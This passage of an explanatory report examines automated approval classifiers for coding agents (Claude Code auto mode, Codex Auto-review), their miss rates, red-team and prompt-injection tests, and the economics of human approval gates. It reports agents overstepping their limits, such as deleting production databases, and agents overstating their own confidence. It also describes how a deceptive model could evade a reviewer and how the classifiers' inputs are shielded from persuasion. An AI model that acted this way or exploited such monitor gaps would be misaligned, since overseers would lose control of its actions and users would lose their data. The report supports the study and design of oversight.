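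2. The harness allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. The deletion affects a shared server, so it goes on to the classifier.
3. A fast filter answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking, and it flags the deletion.
4. The same model reads the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. It checks the action against more than twenty default rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. It blocks the deletion because the request was vague, the loss would be permanent, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

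The classifier is instructed to judge a command by its effect, whatever its wording. If the agent writes commands into a file and then runs the file, the classifier evaluates the commands in the file.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls.

Removing the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Removing the tool results protects the classifier from hostile text. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a web address, the classifier never reads it, but can still recognise that the user didn't ask for the passwords to be sent.

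Anthropic also found that adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at recognising overreaches. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overreaches but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The disadvantage is that the classifier cannot tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, it could have found the job's number in a database or invented it. This would be a serious limit in the invoice system. A payment call contains an amount and an account number, but the purchase order and the supplier's record reach the agent as tool results, which the classifier does not see. The classifier could notice a payment that nobody had requested, but not that a payment of $8,400 should have been $4,800. It checks whether the agent has the authority to act, so the company would still need a program or a critic to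 check that the payment is correct.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now also gives the classifier the project's written instructions and, before a command that would discard work, a report of any unsaved changes. Developers can attach a note to a tool's result for the classifier to read. An invoice system could use such a note to report whether an account number matches the one on record.

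A separate probe scans tool results before the main agent reads them. If a result seems to contain hostile instructions, the probe adds a warning.

### Checks at handoffs

A subagent receives its task from the supervisor agent, but in the subagent's context it looks like an instruction from the user. A supervisor that had exceeded its authority could therefore pass on an order that seemed authorised. To prevent this, the classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with the user's own messages.

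Suppose a staff member tells the invoice system to pay this month's invoices, and the supervisor agent instructs a worker agent to replace a supplier's bank details first. A classifier given only the worker's context would treat the change as a direct order. The check at the handoff can detect that the staff member never asked for it.

While the subagent works, each of its actions goes through the same steps as the main agent's. When it finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and final report, because hostile text may have hijacked it. If the classifier finds a problem, the harness still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top. By then the subagent has acted, and the parent agent decides how to respond. A warning may not be enough, since many of Vaid's agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected.

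The classifier now also reviews messages that one agent sends to another before Claude Code delivers them.

### What happens after a block

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the block as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session. In most sessions, the reason given for a block is now only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration".

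After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. Auto mode resumes once the person approves an action. Independent false alarms would rarely trigger this pause, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take an average of 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 false alarms. Anthropic states that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, which would lead it to make the same mistake each time. They can also mean the agent keeps trying to do something dangerous.

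The fallback offers limited protection against a persistent agent. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and judges each attempt independently, the chance that one attempt gets through before three blocks in a row is:

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

The real figure could be much lower, because a classifier that recognises an action as unauthorised will probably recognise a close variant too.

The fallback also works only if a person is available to ask. In March, a session without a user interface ended when it reached either limit. Now the agent skips the blocked action and continues its other work. An invoice system running overnight would need its own way to alert staff, or a blocked payment could go unnoticed until the supplier complained.

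Claude Code also handles abstentions separately from ordinary blocks, at least in part. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, the action does not run. When Anthropic's servers run the review, the harness can stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. This would limit the kind of silent failure that blocked nearly every proof in Xu and colleagues' three-critic panel.

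### What the March tests measured

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overreaches, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaches missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoned check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

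The reasoned check runs only on what the filter flags, so its rates measure what it adds to the filter. It clears about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but also about 11% of the overreaches and about 4% of the leaks that the filter had correctly flagged. The 11% is a rough estimate because it represents only five or six of the 52 cases.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent proposes a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier identifies the force-push as dangerous but accepts the request as consent, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. It can also treat approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of a new one. In the invoice system, a classifier could mistake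 permission to pay one instalment for permission to pay the next.

Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Under the current rules, a user who wants to clear a block must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers one action, and some blocks remain whatever the user writes.

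A prohibition in the conversation, such as "don't push", stays in force until the user lifts it. However, the classifier has to find it in the transcript each time, and the harness may remove it when shortening a long transcript. Anthropic recommends a fixed "deny" rule when the user needs a guarantee.

The March results come from a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, and the rules have also changed, so the current error rates may differ.

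### Less harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic reported that 2.4% of real sessions in auto mode involved serious unrequested harm in May and June 2026, compared with 6.3% of sessions with manual approval. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, where 7 represents damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level.

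The comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. This selection could produce a gap even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be exactly 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions in either group, so readers cannot rule this out.

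The grading may also favour auto mode. The classifier typically errs by misjudging consent, and the grader had to judge consent too. If the grader made the same mistake, it would count some of the harm the classifier let through as harm the user had requested.

Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects. If auto mode sessions contained more actions, however, each had more chances to go wrong, which could bias the comparison against auto mode. The result is encouraging, but it cannot show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

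Customer accounts provide weaker evidence. Gusto, a software company, found that auto mode blocked at least one action in roughly 10% of its sessions, and *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, would still have about a 10% chance of a block.

### OpenAI's alternative

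Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex normally works in a sandbox and must ask the user for permission to do anything outside it. With Auto-review, a second agent decides on those requests instead. The second agent cannot widen the sandbox, and it does not review actions that the sandbox already permits.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, use 10,000 actions inside OpenAI to illustrate how an automated reviewer reduces interruptions. Of these actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. A person would therefore have been interrupted three times instead of 720.

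The two systems differ most in what the checker can read:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a review | Most actions beyond reading and editing project files | Requests to leave the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval |
| What the checker reads | User's messages, tool calls, project instructions | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results |
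| Further checks | The harness reports unsaved changes | The reviewer can look things up itself but rarely does |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| At the limit | The person starts receiving prompts again | The agent's turn ends |

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a Codex reviewer that reads tool results, so it could compare a payment with the purchase order. The classifier in Claude Code cannot do this because it does not see those results. But reading them also makes the Codex reviewer more exposed to any hostile text they contain. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same actions, although Anthropic's experiment favoured leaving tool results out.

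Codex distinguishes a review that times out from a rejection, and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove an action unsafe. A user can overrule a rejection, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can reject it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of rejection.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. The 0.9% it did not approve may overstate its false-alarm rate, because some of those users may have approved something dangerous. The figure also covers only requests to leave the sandbox, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%.

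The reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial overreaches, while Claude Code missed 17% of real ones. These rates don't show which system catches more, because the real cases may be harder and Anthropic had only 52 of them.

Both companies have changed their systems since these tests. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that Auto-review is mandatory for Codex inside OpenAI and that it has blocked attempts to disable safety monitoring since an October update.

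### Red-team results

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, red-teamed auto mode, attacking it on Anthropic's behalf to find weaknesses. Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of these attacks, the improved one missed about 8%.

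Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test both companies' systems against hidden instructions in material that the agents read.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the check | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

These results do not show that auto mode is the better check, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it and left it almost nothing to stop. Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test also used the version of Auto-review from before the August release.

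OpenAI's red teams found that Auto-review sometimes approved commands it should have left to the user. Trębacz and colleagues therefore warn against treating it as a guarantee. They add that it would not reliably stop a model that deliberately hid its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or act inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. OpenAI combines Auto-review with sandboxing and activity monitoring when it runs long-lived agents.

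### Replacing people, except when the stakes are high

The case for replacing human approval with an automated check depends on what people would do otherwise. A classifier that misses 17% of overreaches still prevents most of them, which is better than having no check. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files and found that this happened most often when users had given Codex full access without the sandbox or Auto-review. The classifier also compares well with a person who approves by habit, as the study of 1,053 testers found.

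Careful human review is a harder standard for an automated check to meet. In March, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who checks every action attentively. On the March figures, such a person would have to catch more than 83% of overreaches to do better than the classifier. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people stopped 75.8% of unsafe requests with the most helpful display. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that human review alone may not reach that level.

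It can still make sense for a person to review high-stakes changes. There are usually few of them, so each can get more attention, and the reviewer may know things the classifier isn't given, such as a planned outage. The harm from a missed error can also far outweigh the time a review takes.

Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed follow this approach. One at Gusto checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. One at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but personally reviews comments on other teams' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be typical.

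Human review would be safest in addition to the classifier, but in Claude Code it sometimes replaces the classifier. A developer can mark a tool, such as one that makes payments, as always requiring a person's response. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code then asks the person directly, without running the classifier. This prevents the classifier from approving a payment by itself, but a distracted approver no longer has the classifier as a backup. A company that wants both checks would have to run its own automated check before the request reaches the approver.

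Automated approval has continued to spread since October, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for subscribers on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In Claude Code, auto mode is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Sessions start with manual approval in some cases, such as at organisations with settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

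Some projects also let a model approve finished code. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers. The reviewer is based on a Meta system that accepts low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a language model's review. By default, though, Claude Code's classifier blocks its agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved.

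## Which steps should wait for a person's approval?

A step should wait for a person's approval when the loss the person is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of asking. Under plausible assumptions, the company that pays suppliers should require approval for changes to bank details and for payments, but not for reading invoices, matching them or drafting payments. However, if the approver missed as much as the testers in Anthropic's study did, requiring approval for payments would cost slightly more than it saved.

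### The approval rule

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, and L the average loss from a wrong action that a rejection at this point would still avoid. Let d be the approver's catch rate and c the cost of one review, including the delay. Without a gate, the expected loss is pL. With a gate, the company pays for every review and still suffers the errors that the approver misses:

c + p(1 − d)L

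The gate pays if this is less than pL, which simplifies to:

p × d × L > c

If 1% of payments are wrong, each wrong payment costs $2,000 and the approver catches half of them, each review saves $10 on average. Requiring approval is worthwhile if a review costs less than $10.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a condition for a similar decision, whether a person should check a value that software has read from a document. Let q be the chance that the value is correct and r the chance that it is still wrong after review. Accepting it costs (1 − q)L on average and reviewing it costs c + rL, so review is better when:

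q < 1 − r − c/L

The two conditions agree. The chance of being correct is q = 1 − p. An error remains after review only if there was one and the approver missed it, so r = p(1 − d). Substituting both gives:

1 − p < 1 − p(1 − d) − c/L

This reduces to pd > c/L, and multiplying by L gives the approval rule.

Lonkar's r can also include errors that reviewers introduce, which the shorter rule leaves out. If an approver wrongly changes one sound payment in 500, the $10 benefit falls to about $6. The cost of rejecting sound payments belongs in c. If an approver stops 5% of them and each costs $20 to sort out, that adds about $1 to every review.

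Some versions of the rule assume a perfect reviewer. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) has the agent escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L, which is Lonkar's condition with r set to zero. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's study, that assumption makes the benefit of a gate look about seven times as large as it is.

### The rule applied to six steps

The figures below are invented. A reviewer costs $1 a minute, including the cost of delay, and catches 50% of errors at every gate. One payment in 100 reaches the payment tool with an error from reading, matching or drafting. Each of these errors costs the company $2,000 on average, after subtracting any money it recovers. A false account number costs $20,000, because several payments may go to it before the supplier complains.

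| Step | p | L | c | p × d × L | Does a gate pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | 0.3% | $1,000 | $2 | $1.50 | No |
| 2. Match it to an order | 0.5% | $1,000 | $4 | $2.50 | No |
| 3. Change stored bank details | 1% | $20,000 | $15 | $100 | Yes |
| 4. Draft the payment | 0.2% | $1,000 | $3 | $1.00 | No |
| 5. Execute the payment | 1% | $2,000 | $3 | $10 | Yes |
| 6. Email the supplier | 1% | $150 | $1 | $0.75 | No |

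L is only $1,000 for steps 1, 2 and 4 because the payment gate would stop half of the errors from those steps anyway. A better approver would not make these early gates worth their cost, because the same person would also catch more errors at the payment gate, leaving less loss for the early gates to prevent. The benefit of each early gate is p × d(1 − d) × $2,000, which is highest when the catch rate d is 50%, as in the table.

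The payment gate doesn't protect against a false account number in the same way, because the draft will match the altered record. Step 3 therefore needs its own gate. The $15 pays for a phone call to the supplier on a number the company already had.

A gate breaks even when its catch rate equals c divided by pL, which is 7.5% for bank details, 15% for payments and 67% for emails. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's study, the payment gate saves only $2.72 for every $3 spent, while the gate on bank details saves $27 for every $15. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment reached a catch rate of 75.8% with the most helpful display, and at that rate even the email gate saves slightly more than it costs.

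The rule can also set a limit below which payments go through without a person's approval. With these figures, a payment needs review only if an error would cost more than $600. With a 13.6% catch rate, the limit rises to about $2,200. If the company has too few reviewers for every gate that saves money, it can rank gates by the amount saved per minute of review, which is $6.67 for bank details and $3.33 for payments.

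### What makes the avoidable loss large

**Irreversibility.** An agent used an access token it had found on disk to delete a production database belonging to a customer of Railway, a cloud-hosting company. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API the agent used deleted data immediately (Abdelwahab, Railway blog). Railway recovered the data and announced the same 48-hour window for the API (Railway, 2026).

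A window like this lowers L only if someone notices errors in time. If finance staff would notice 60% of wrong payments within a day, scheduling payments a day ahead would cut L from $2,000 to $800. The payment gate would then save $4 per review instead of $10.

**Effects on outsiders.** If an agent emails one supplier's prices to a competitor, the supplier bears most of the damage. A company that counts only its own losses will set L too low and require approval for too few steps.

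An approval rule based on the size of each order can miss the harm done by an agent with wide scope. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) describe an imaginary purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. Hidden text on a vendor's web page instructs it to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent then places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Every order is within the limit, so the rule never sends one to a person for approval.

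To allow for such repetition, they let the harm per action grow with a, the share of actions that nobody reviews. If h is the expected harm from an isolated unreviewed action and β measures how strongly errors spread, the average cost per action is:

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

When h is 30% of c and β is 1.5, the best choice in the model is to review about 22% of actions. Following the simple rule would mean reviewing none, because h is less than c. Nobody has measured β for a working system, so the model supports reviewing a sample of low-stakes, repetitive actions but can't be used to work out how large that sample should be.

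Giving an agent a new permission should wait for a person's approval, because the risk includes everything the agent could later do with it. Raising an agent's payment limit or adding a company to the list of approved suppliers moves no money, but either can make many later losses possible. Such changes are rare, so reviewing all of them takes little time.

### Approve the action or the plan?

A gate usually belongs just before the irreversible action. One review there can catch errors from every earlier step, which is why the table shows a 1% error rate in work reaching the payment gate and 0.5% or less at the earlier gates. A gate after the action can't prevent it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says a checkpoint after payment "records consent too late".

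If a person approves an action too early, the action may change before it is carried out. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved. In their design, the approval record includes a digital fingerprint of the exact item, the evidence Alice saw and the version of the policy in force. A small program holds the only credential for the final action. It compares the pending action with the record and blocks it if the item has changed or the workflow took a path the approval did not cover.

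For payments, the program would hold the bank credential, so an agent could not bypass the gate by calling the bank itself. This setup would have stopped the Bank-World transfer that exceeded the approved amount. The design also attaches a key to each approved action, so a payment can be retried after a lost connection without being made twice, provided the bank's system recognises the key.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on artificial workflows, where it rejected every kind of fault they inserted, including missing gates and gates of the wrong type. They also reconstructed approval records from 271,035 traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. They did not compare the design with an approval system already in use, so the tests show that it is feasible but not that it prevents more errors.

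Approving a plan is better when much of the loss would occur before the final action. Suppose a supervisor agent plans to apply a new discount policy to 400 invoices. If it has misread the policy, staff will have to redo 400 drafts at $5 each, a loss of $2,000 even if no payment goes out. With a 5% chance of a misreading and an approver who catches only 20% of flawed plans, reviewing the plan saves $20 on average, which is worth a ten-minute review. The payments still need separate approval because the plan contains no amounts or account numbers.

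### Combining a critic with a person

Let k be the critic's catch rate. If a person sees only what the critic flags and can overrule it, an error stops only when both catch it:

combined catch rate = k × d

If either can block the payment, an error gets through only when both miss it:

combined catch rate = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − d)

With k at 80% and d at 50%, the first arrangement catches 40% of errors and the second catches 90%. Both formulas assume that the person is equally good at spotting errors the critic catches and errors it misses.

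The next table applies this to 1,000 payments, ten of them wrong, at $2,000 per error and $3 per review. The critic also flags 4% of sound payments, so it flags about 48 in all. In the last two rows, any payment the critic blocks stays blocked until staff recheck it against the original records. The example assumes that each recheck costs $10 and always gives the right answer. The savings leave out the cost of the critic and any false alarms by the approver.

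| Arrangement | Errors caught | Payments an approver reviews | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | 50% | 1,000 | $7,000 |
| A person reviews the critic's flags and can overrule them | 40% | 48 | about $7,900 |
| The critic's block stands until a full recheck | 80% | 0 | about $15,500 |
| The same, and a person also reviews everything the critic passed | 90% | 952 | about $14,700 |

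If a person can overrule the critic after a quick look, half of what the critic catches gets through. There are only 48 flags, so the company can check each one properly.

The last arrangement catches the most errors but saves less than the critic alone. After the critic removes 80% of the errors, only 0.21% of the remaining payments are wrong. Having a person review each of these payments costs $3 per payment and saves $2.10 on average. The extra review is worth its cost only when an error would cost more than about $2,860, so the company could have the critic check every payment and a person review only the large ones.

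A cheap critic can also save money by reducing the number of reviews. In the formula that Wang and colleagues give for this, screening costs less than reviewing everything if:

cost of screening < (1 − share flagged) × cost of review

Here the critic could cost up to $2.86 per payment. The formula compares only the costs of checking, so it doesn't account for errors that the critic lets through.

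The 90% figure assumes that the approver is equally likely to catch an error whether or not the critic caught it. That is optimistic, because the testers in Anthropic's study did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. If the approver in the example catches only 20% of the errors that the critic misses, the two together catch 84%. The company should therefore measure how many of the critic's misses its approvers catch. When the critic flags a payment and supplies evidence, the approver may do better because the evidence shows them where to look.

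### Rules, confidence and flags

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes three ways a human review can start: the application requires it for certain actions, an agent requests it when uncertain, or the orchestrator starts it after detecting a pattern such as rising costs. A critic's flag can also start a review.

A fixed rule, such as "hold every change of bank details", is predictable, and the harness can enforce it whatever the agent concludes, but it catches only the risks its author foresaw. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) tested this with a sales assistant that handled 1,512 simulated decisions about price quotes. Fixed rules sent 643 of them to a manager, for example because a discount exceeded the salesperson's authority. Of the other 869, the rules missed 49 that were risky because the next day's costs would push the profit margin below the company's minimum.

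The full system also used a model's judgment and its confidence. It escalated 11 of the 49 risky decisions to a manager, passed 23 to the salesperson because the model was unsure, and missed 15. It also escalated 90 other decisions to the manager unnecessarily. The salesperson received 295 decisions in total, and a random selection of that size would have included about 17 risky ones, so selecting decisions by low confidence caught only about six more than chance.

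An agent's confidence is an especially weak trigger for approval when errors are expensive. The payment gate is worth using whenever the chance of an error is above 0.3%, so the agent's confidence would have to show whether it was more or less than 99.7% likely to be right. In Liu and Du's study, the model's confidence differed from its true accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points when they calculated it from the probabilities of its answers, and by 12.5 points when the model stated it in words. Even an average error of 1.6 points is too large for a 0.3% threshold.

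Other agents predict their own success much less accurately. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks. An incentive to appear reliable makes overconfidence worse. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), an agent answering mathematics questions overstated its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when asked directly and by 19 when playing a game that rewarded it for being trusted. The difference between its confidence in right and wrong answers was also half as large in the game.

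Models differ in how accurate a prediction must be before they act on it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models predictions with a stated accuracy and asked whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to escalate at about 53% accuracy, while GPT-5-nano did so only at 91%. Replacing one model with another could therefore change how many cases reach staff, even if the instructions stay the same. Telling GPT-5-mini that a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of cost-minimising decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. These are small or older models, but the test is easy to repeat on newer ones.

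A critic's flag comes from outside the worker agent and can include evidence, but the critic won't flag a mistake that it shares with the worker. The invoice system could use fixed rules to require a person's review for bank details and large payments, and also require review when a critic flags a problem or an agent abstains or reports low confidence. An agent's high confidence should never cancel a review that a rule requires.

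The trigger should also determine who approves the step, because d depends on whether the approver knows enough to recognise the error. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes looking up the responsible role for each request, so that a compliance question goes to a compliance officer.

### What if nobody knows p or L?

A company rarely knows how often its agents are wrong or what an error will cost. Darapaneni and colleagues concede that nobody has estimated their model's parameters.

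Rough figures are often enough to apply the rule. The gate on bank details costs $15 and saves $100, so it would still save more than it costs if the true value of p × L were only a sixth of the estimate. For payments, the company only needs to know whether more than 0.3% are wrong, and checking a sample of past payments can help it find out.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a company checks n independent cases and finds no errors, Lonkar gives the upper 95% limit on the true error rate as:

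1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 500 correct payments, the limit is 0.6%, which is too high to justify removing the gate. The company would need about 1,000, and more if many of the invoices came from the same supplier and so tested the same thing repeatedly. It would also have to confirm that each payment was right, not just that someone had approved it.

Deciding whether to require approval is harder when the risk is a rare disaster. Suppose each action an agent takes has a one in 100,000 chance of emptying a $5 million account. An approval step that catches half of these errors saves $25 per action on average, so it is worth its cost. But confirming that the chance is so low would take about 300,000 actions without a failure. The average is also misleading when one loss would bankrupt the company, because there would be no later savings to offset it.

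For such actions, the company should require approval because L is large, without waiting for an estimate of p. It should also reduce L, because an approver who catches half the errors leaves half the risk. A daily transfer limit of $50,000 at the bank would cut the largest possible one-day loss by 99%, even if the approver wasn't paying attention.

### A deleted database

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code destroyed the live systems of an online course platform while the platform's owner, Alexey Grigorev, was supervising it. He described the incident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

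Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and records what exists in a *state file*. He had changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform began creating duplicates of systems that already existed. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the files over from his old computer. The agent unpacked them, which replaced the current state file with one that described the live platform. It then proposed running Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought this "looked logical" and let the agent run it.

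The command deleted the database and all the automatic backups he could see. The database held two and a half years of coursework, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. Amazon's cloud division found another copy and restored it after 24 hours.

By this rule, a gate is clearly worthwhile here. Suppose the loss would have been $10,000, a five-minute review costs $5 and the reviewer catches half of the errors. The gate then saves money on average if the chance of an error is above 0.1%. Terraform's information about what existed had already been wrong that evening, so the real chance was probably far higher.

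But a person did consider the command before it ran, much as he would have at an approval gate, and he missed the error. The agent had given him a reason for the command but no list of what it would delete. With only that reason to judge by, d was close to zero, and no value of p or L makes such a gate worthwhile. A list that included the production database would have given him a much better chance of catching the error.

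Claude Code's settings let users require permission for particular actions (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). An extra prompt with the same explanation might not have helped, since Grigorev had already accepted it.

His later changes affect every part of the rule. Keeping the state file in shared storage lowers p. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself, which should raise d but also raises c. Separate backups, which he tests by restoring the database every day, lower L.

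Keeping his new website separate from the course platform would have been a cheaper precaution. The agent had advised this, but he combined them to save about $5 to $10 a month. At $120 a year, separation would have paid for itself if it prevented a $10,000 loss that had more than a 1.2% chance of happening each year.

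## How often should a long task stop for a check?

A long task should stop for a check once the expected loss of work from undetected errors exceeds the effort of checking. If a check takes as much effort as four steps and the agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, that means roughly one check every 20 steps. This applies only to errors that someone can still repair, since an irreversible step needs its check beforehand.

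Suppose a supplier disputes its balance, and a worker agent rebuilds the account from 200 entries, carrying the balance forward each time. A mistake at entry 12 makes every later balance wrong. No money has moved, so the company can still correct every error, but the agent has to redo 9 entries if someone checks at entry 20 and finds the mistake, and 189 if nobody checks until the end.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

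Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise real agents on five tasks, including turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people followed the same pattern. They *confirmed* whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they *diagnosed* the problem by reading the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then *corrected* the agent, which *redid* everything from that step on.

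In five of the 40 attempts, people failed to identify an error. In three of those five, they had noticed that something was wrong but expected the agent to correct it later.

The researchers turned this pattern into a scheduling model. For each step, it needs the chance that the agent gets the step right and three times: how long a person takes to confirm a result, how long to inspect one step during diagnosis, and how long the agent takes to redo a step. The objective is to minimise the expected time until the whole task is correct. If the last verified step is i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time is:

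T(i, j) = confirm + P(all correct) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m between i and j. V is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end, so an algorithm can start at the last step and work backwards to find the best place for each check.

In one simulation, confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing a step takes 10. If the agent goes wrong at step 3 and a person checks after step 4, diagnosis takes 9 seconds and redoing steps 3 and 4 takes 20. If the only check comes after step 16, diagnosis still takes 9 seconds, but redoing steps 3 to 16 takes 140.

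### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. Each of the 48 participants tried both methods in three domains, supervising a simulated agent that made errors copied from real ones.

| Domain | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% |
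| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 7.46% |
| Playing the cooking game Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.64% |

Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. The saving depended on when the error occurred. Tasks with an early error took about 29% less time, those with an error in the middle took about 2% less, and those with a late error took 4.5% more.

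Every trial in the comparison contained exactly one error, so the 13.54% is not a forecast for ordinary work. At the assumed success rates, about a third of tasks would have no errors, and intermediate checks would only slow them down. Other tasks would have several errors, making early checks more valuable.

### What more reliable agents change

For a 16-step task, the model places a check at nearly every step when the agent gets 70% or fewer of its steps right. The number of checks falls quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remains. If reliability varies between steps, the model puts more checks among the less reliable ones. If all steps are equally reliable, the exact positions matter little. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random schedule.

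The agents behind these figures were weaker than those of late 2026. Zhou and colleagues took their success rates from trial runs with earlier agents and note that those rates are consistent with benchmarks on which agents completed about 30% of multi-step tasks. But current agents still often fail on long jobs. In Bank-World, the four models Rupawalla tested fully completed between 34% and 55% of their attempts.

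The table applies the simulation's three times to a very long task to show what better agents would change. The last column is the average time spent checking, diagnosing and redoing per correct step.

| Steps the agent gets right | Best interval between checks | Overhead per step |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 4 steps | 6.4 seconds |
| 99% | 12 steps | 1.8 seconds |
| 99.9% | 39 steps | 0.5 seconds |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors therefore needs about a third as many checks. At 99%, a 16-step task needs only its final check, but the 200-entry account still needs about 17. These figures are rough, and at 70% the same calculation gives a check every two steps, less often than in the published schedule.

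### The square-root rule

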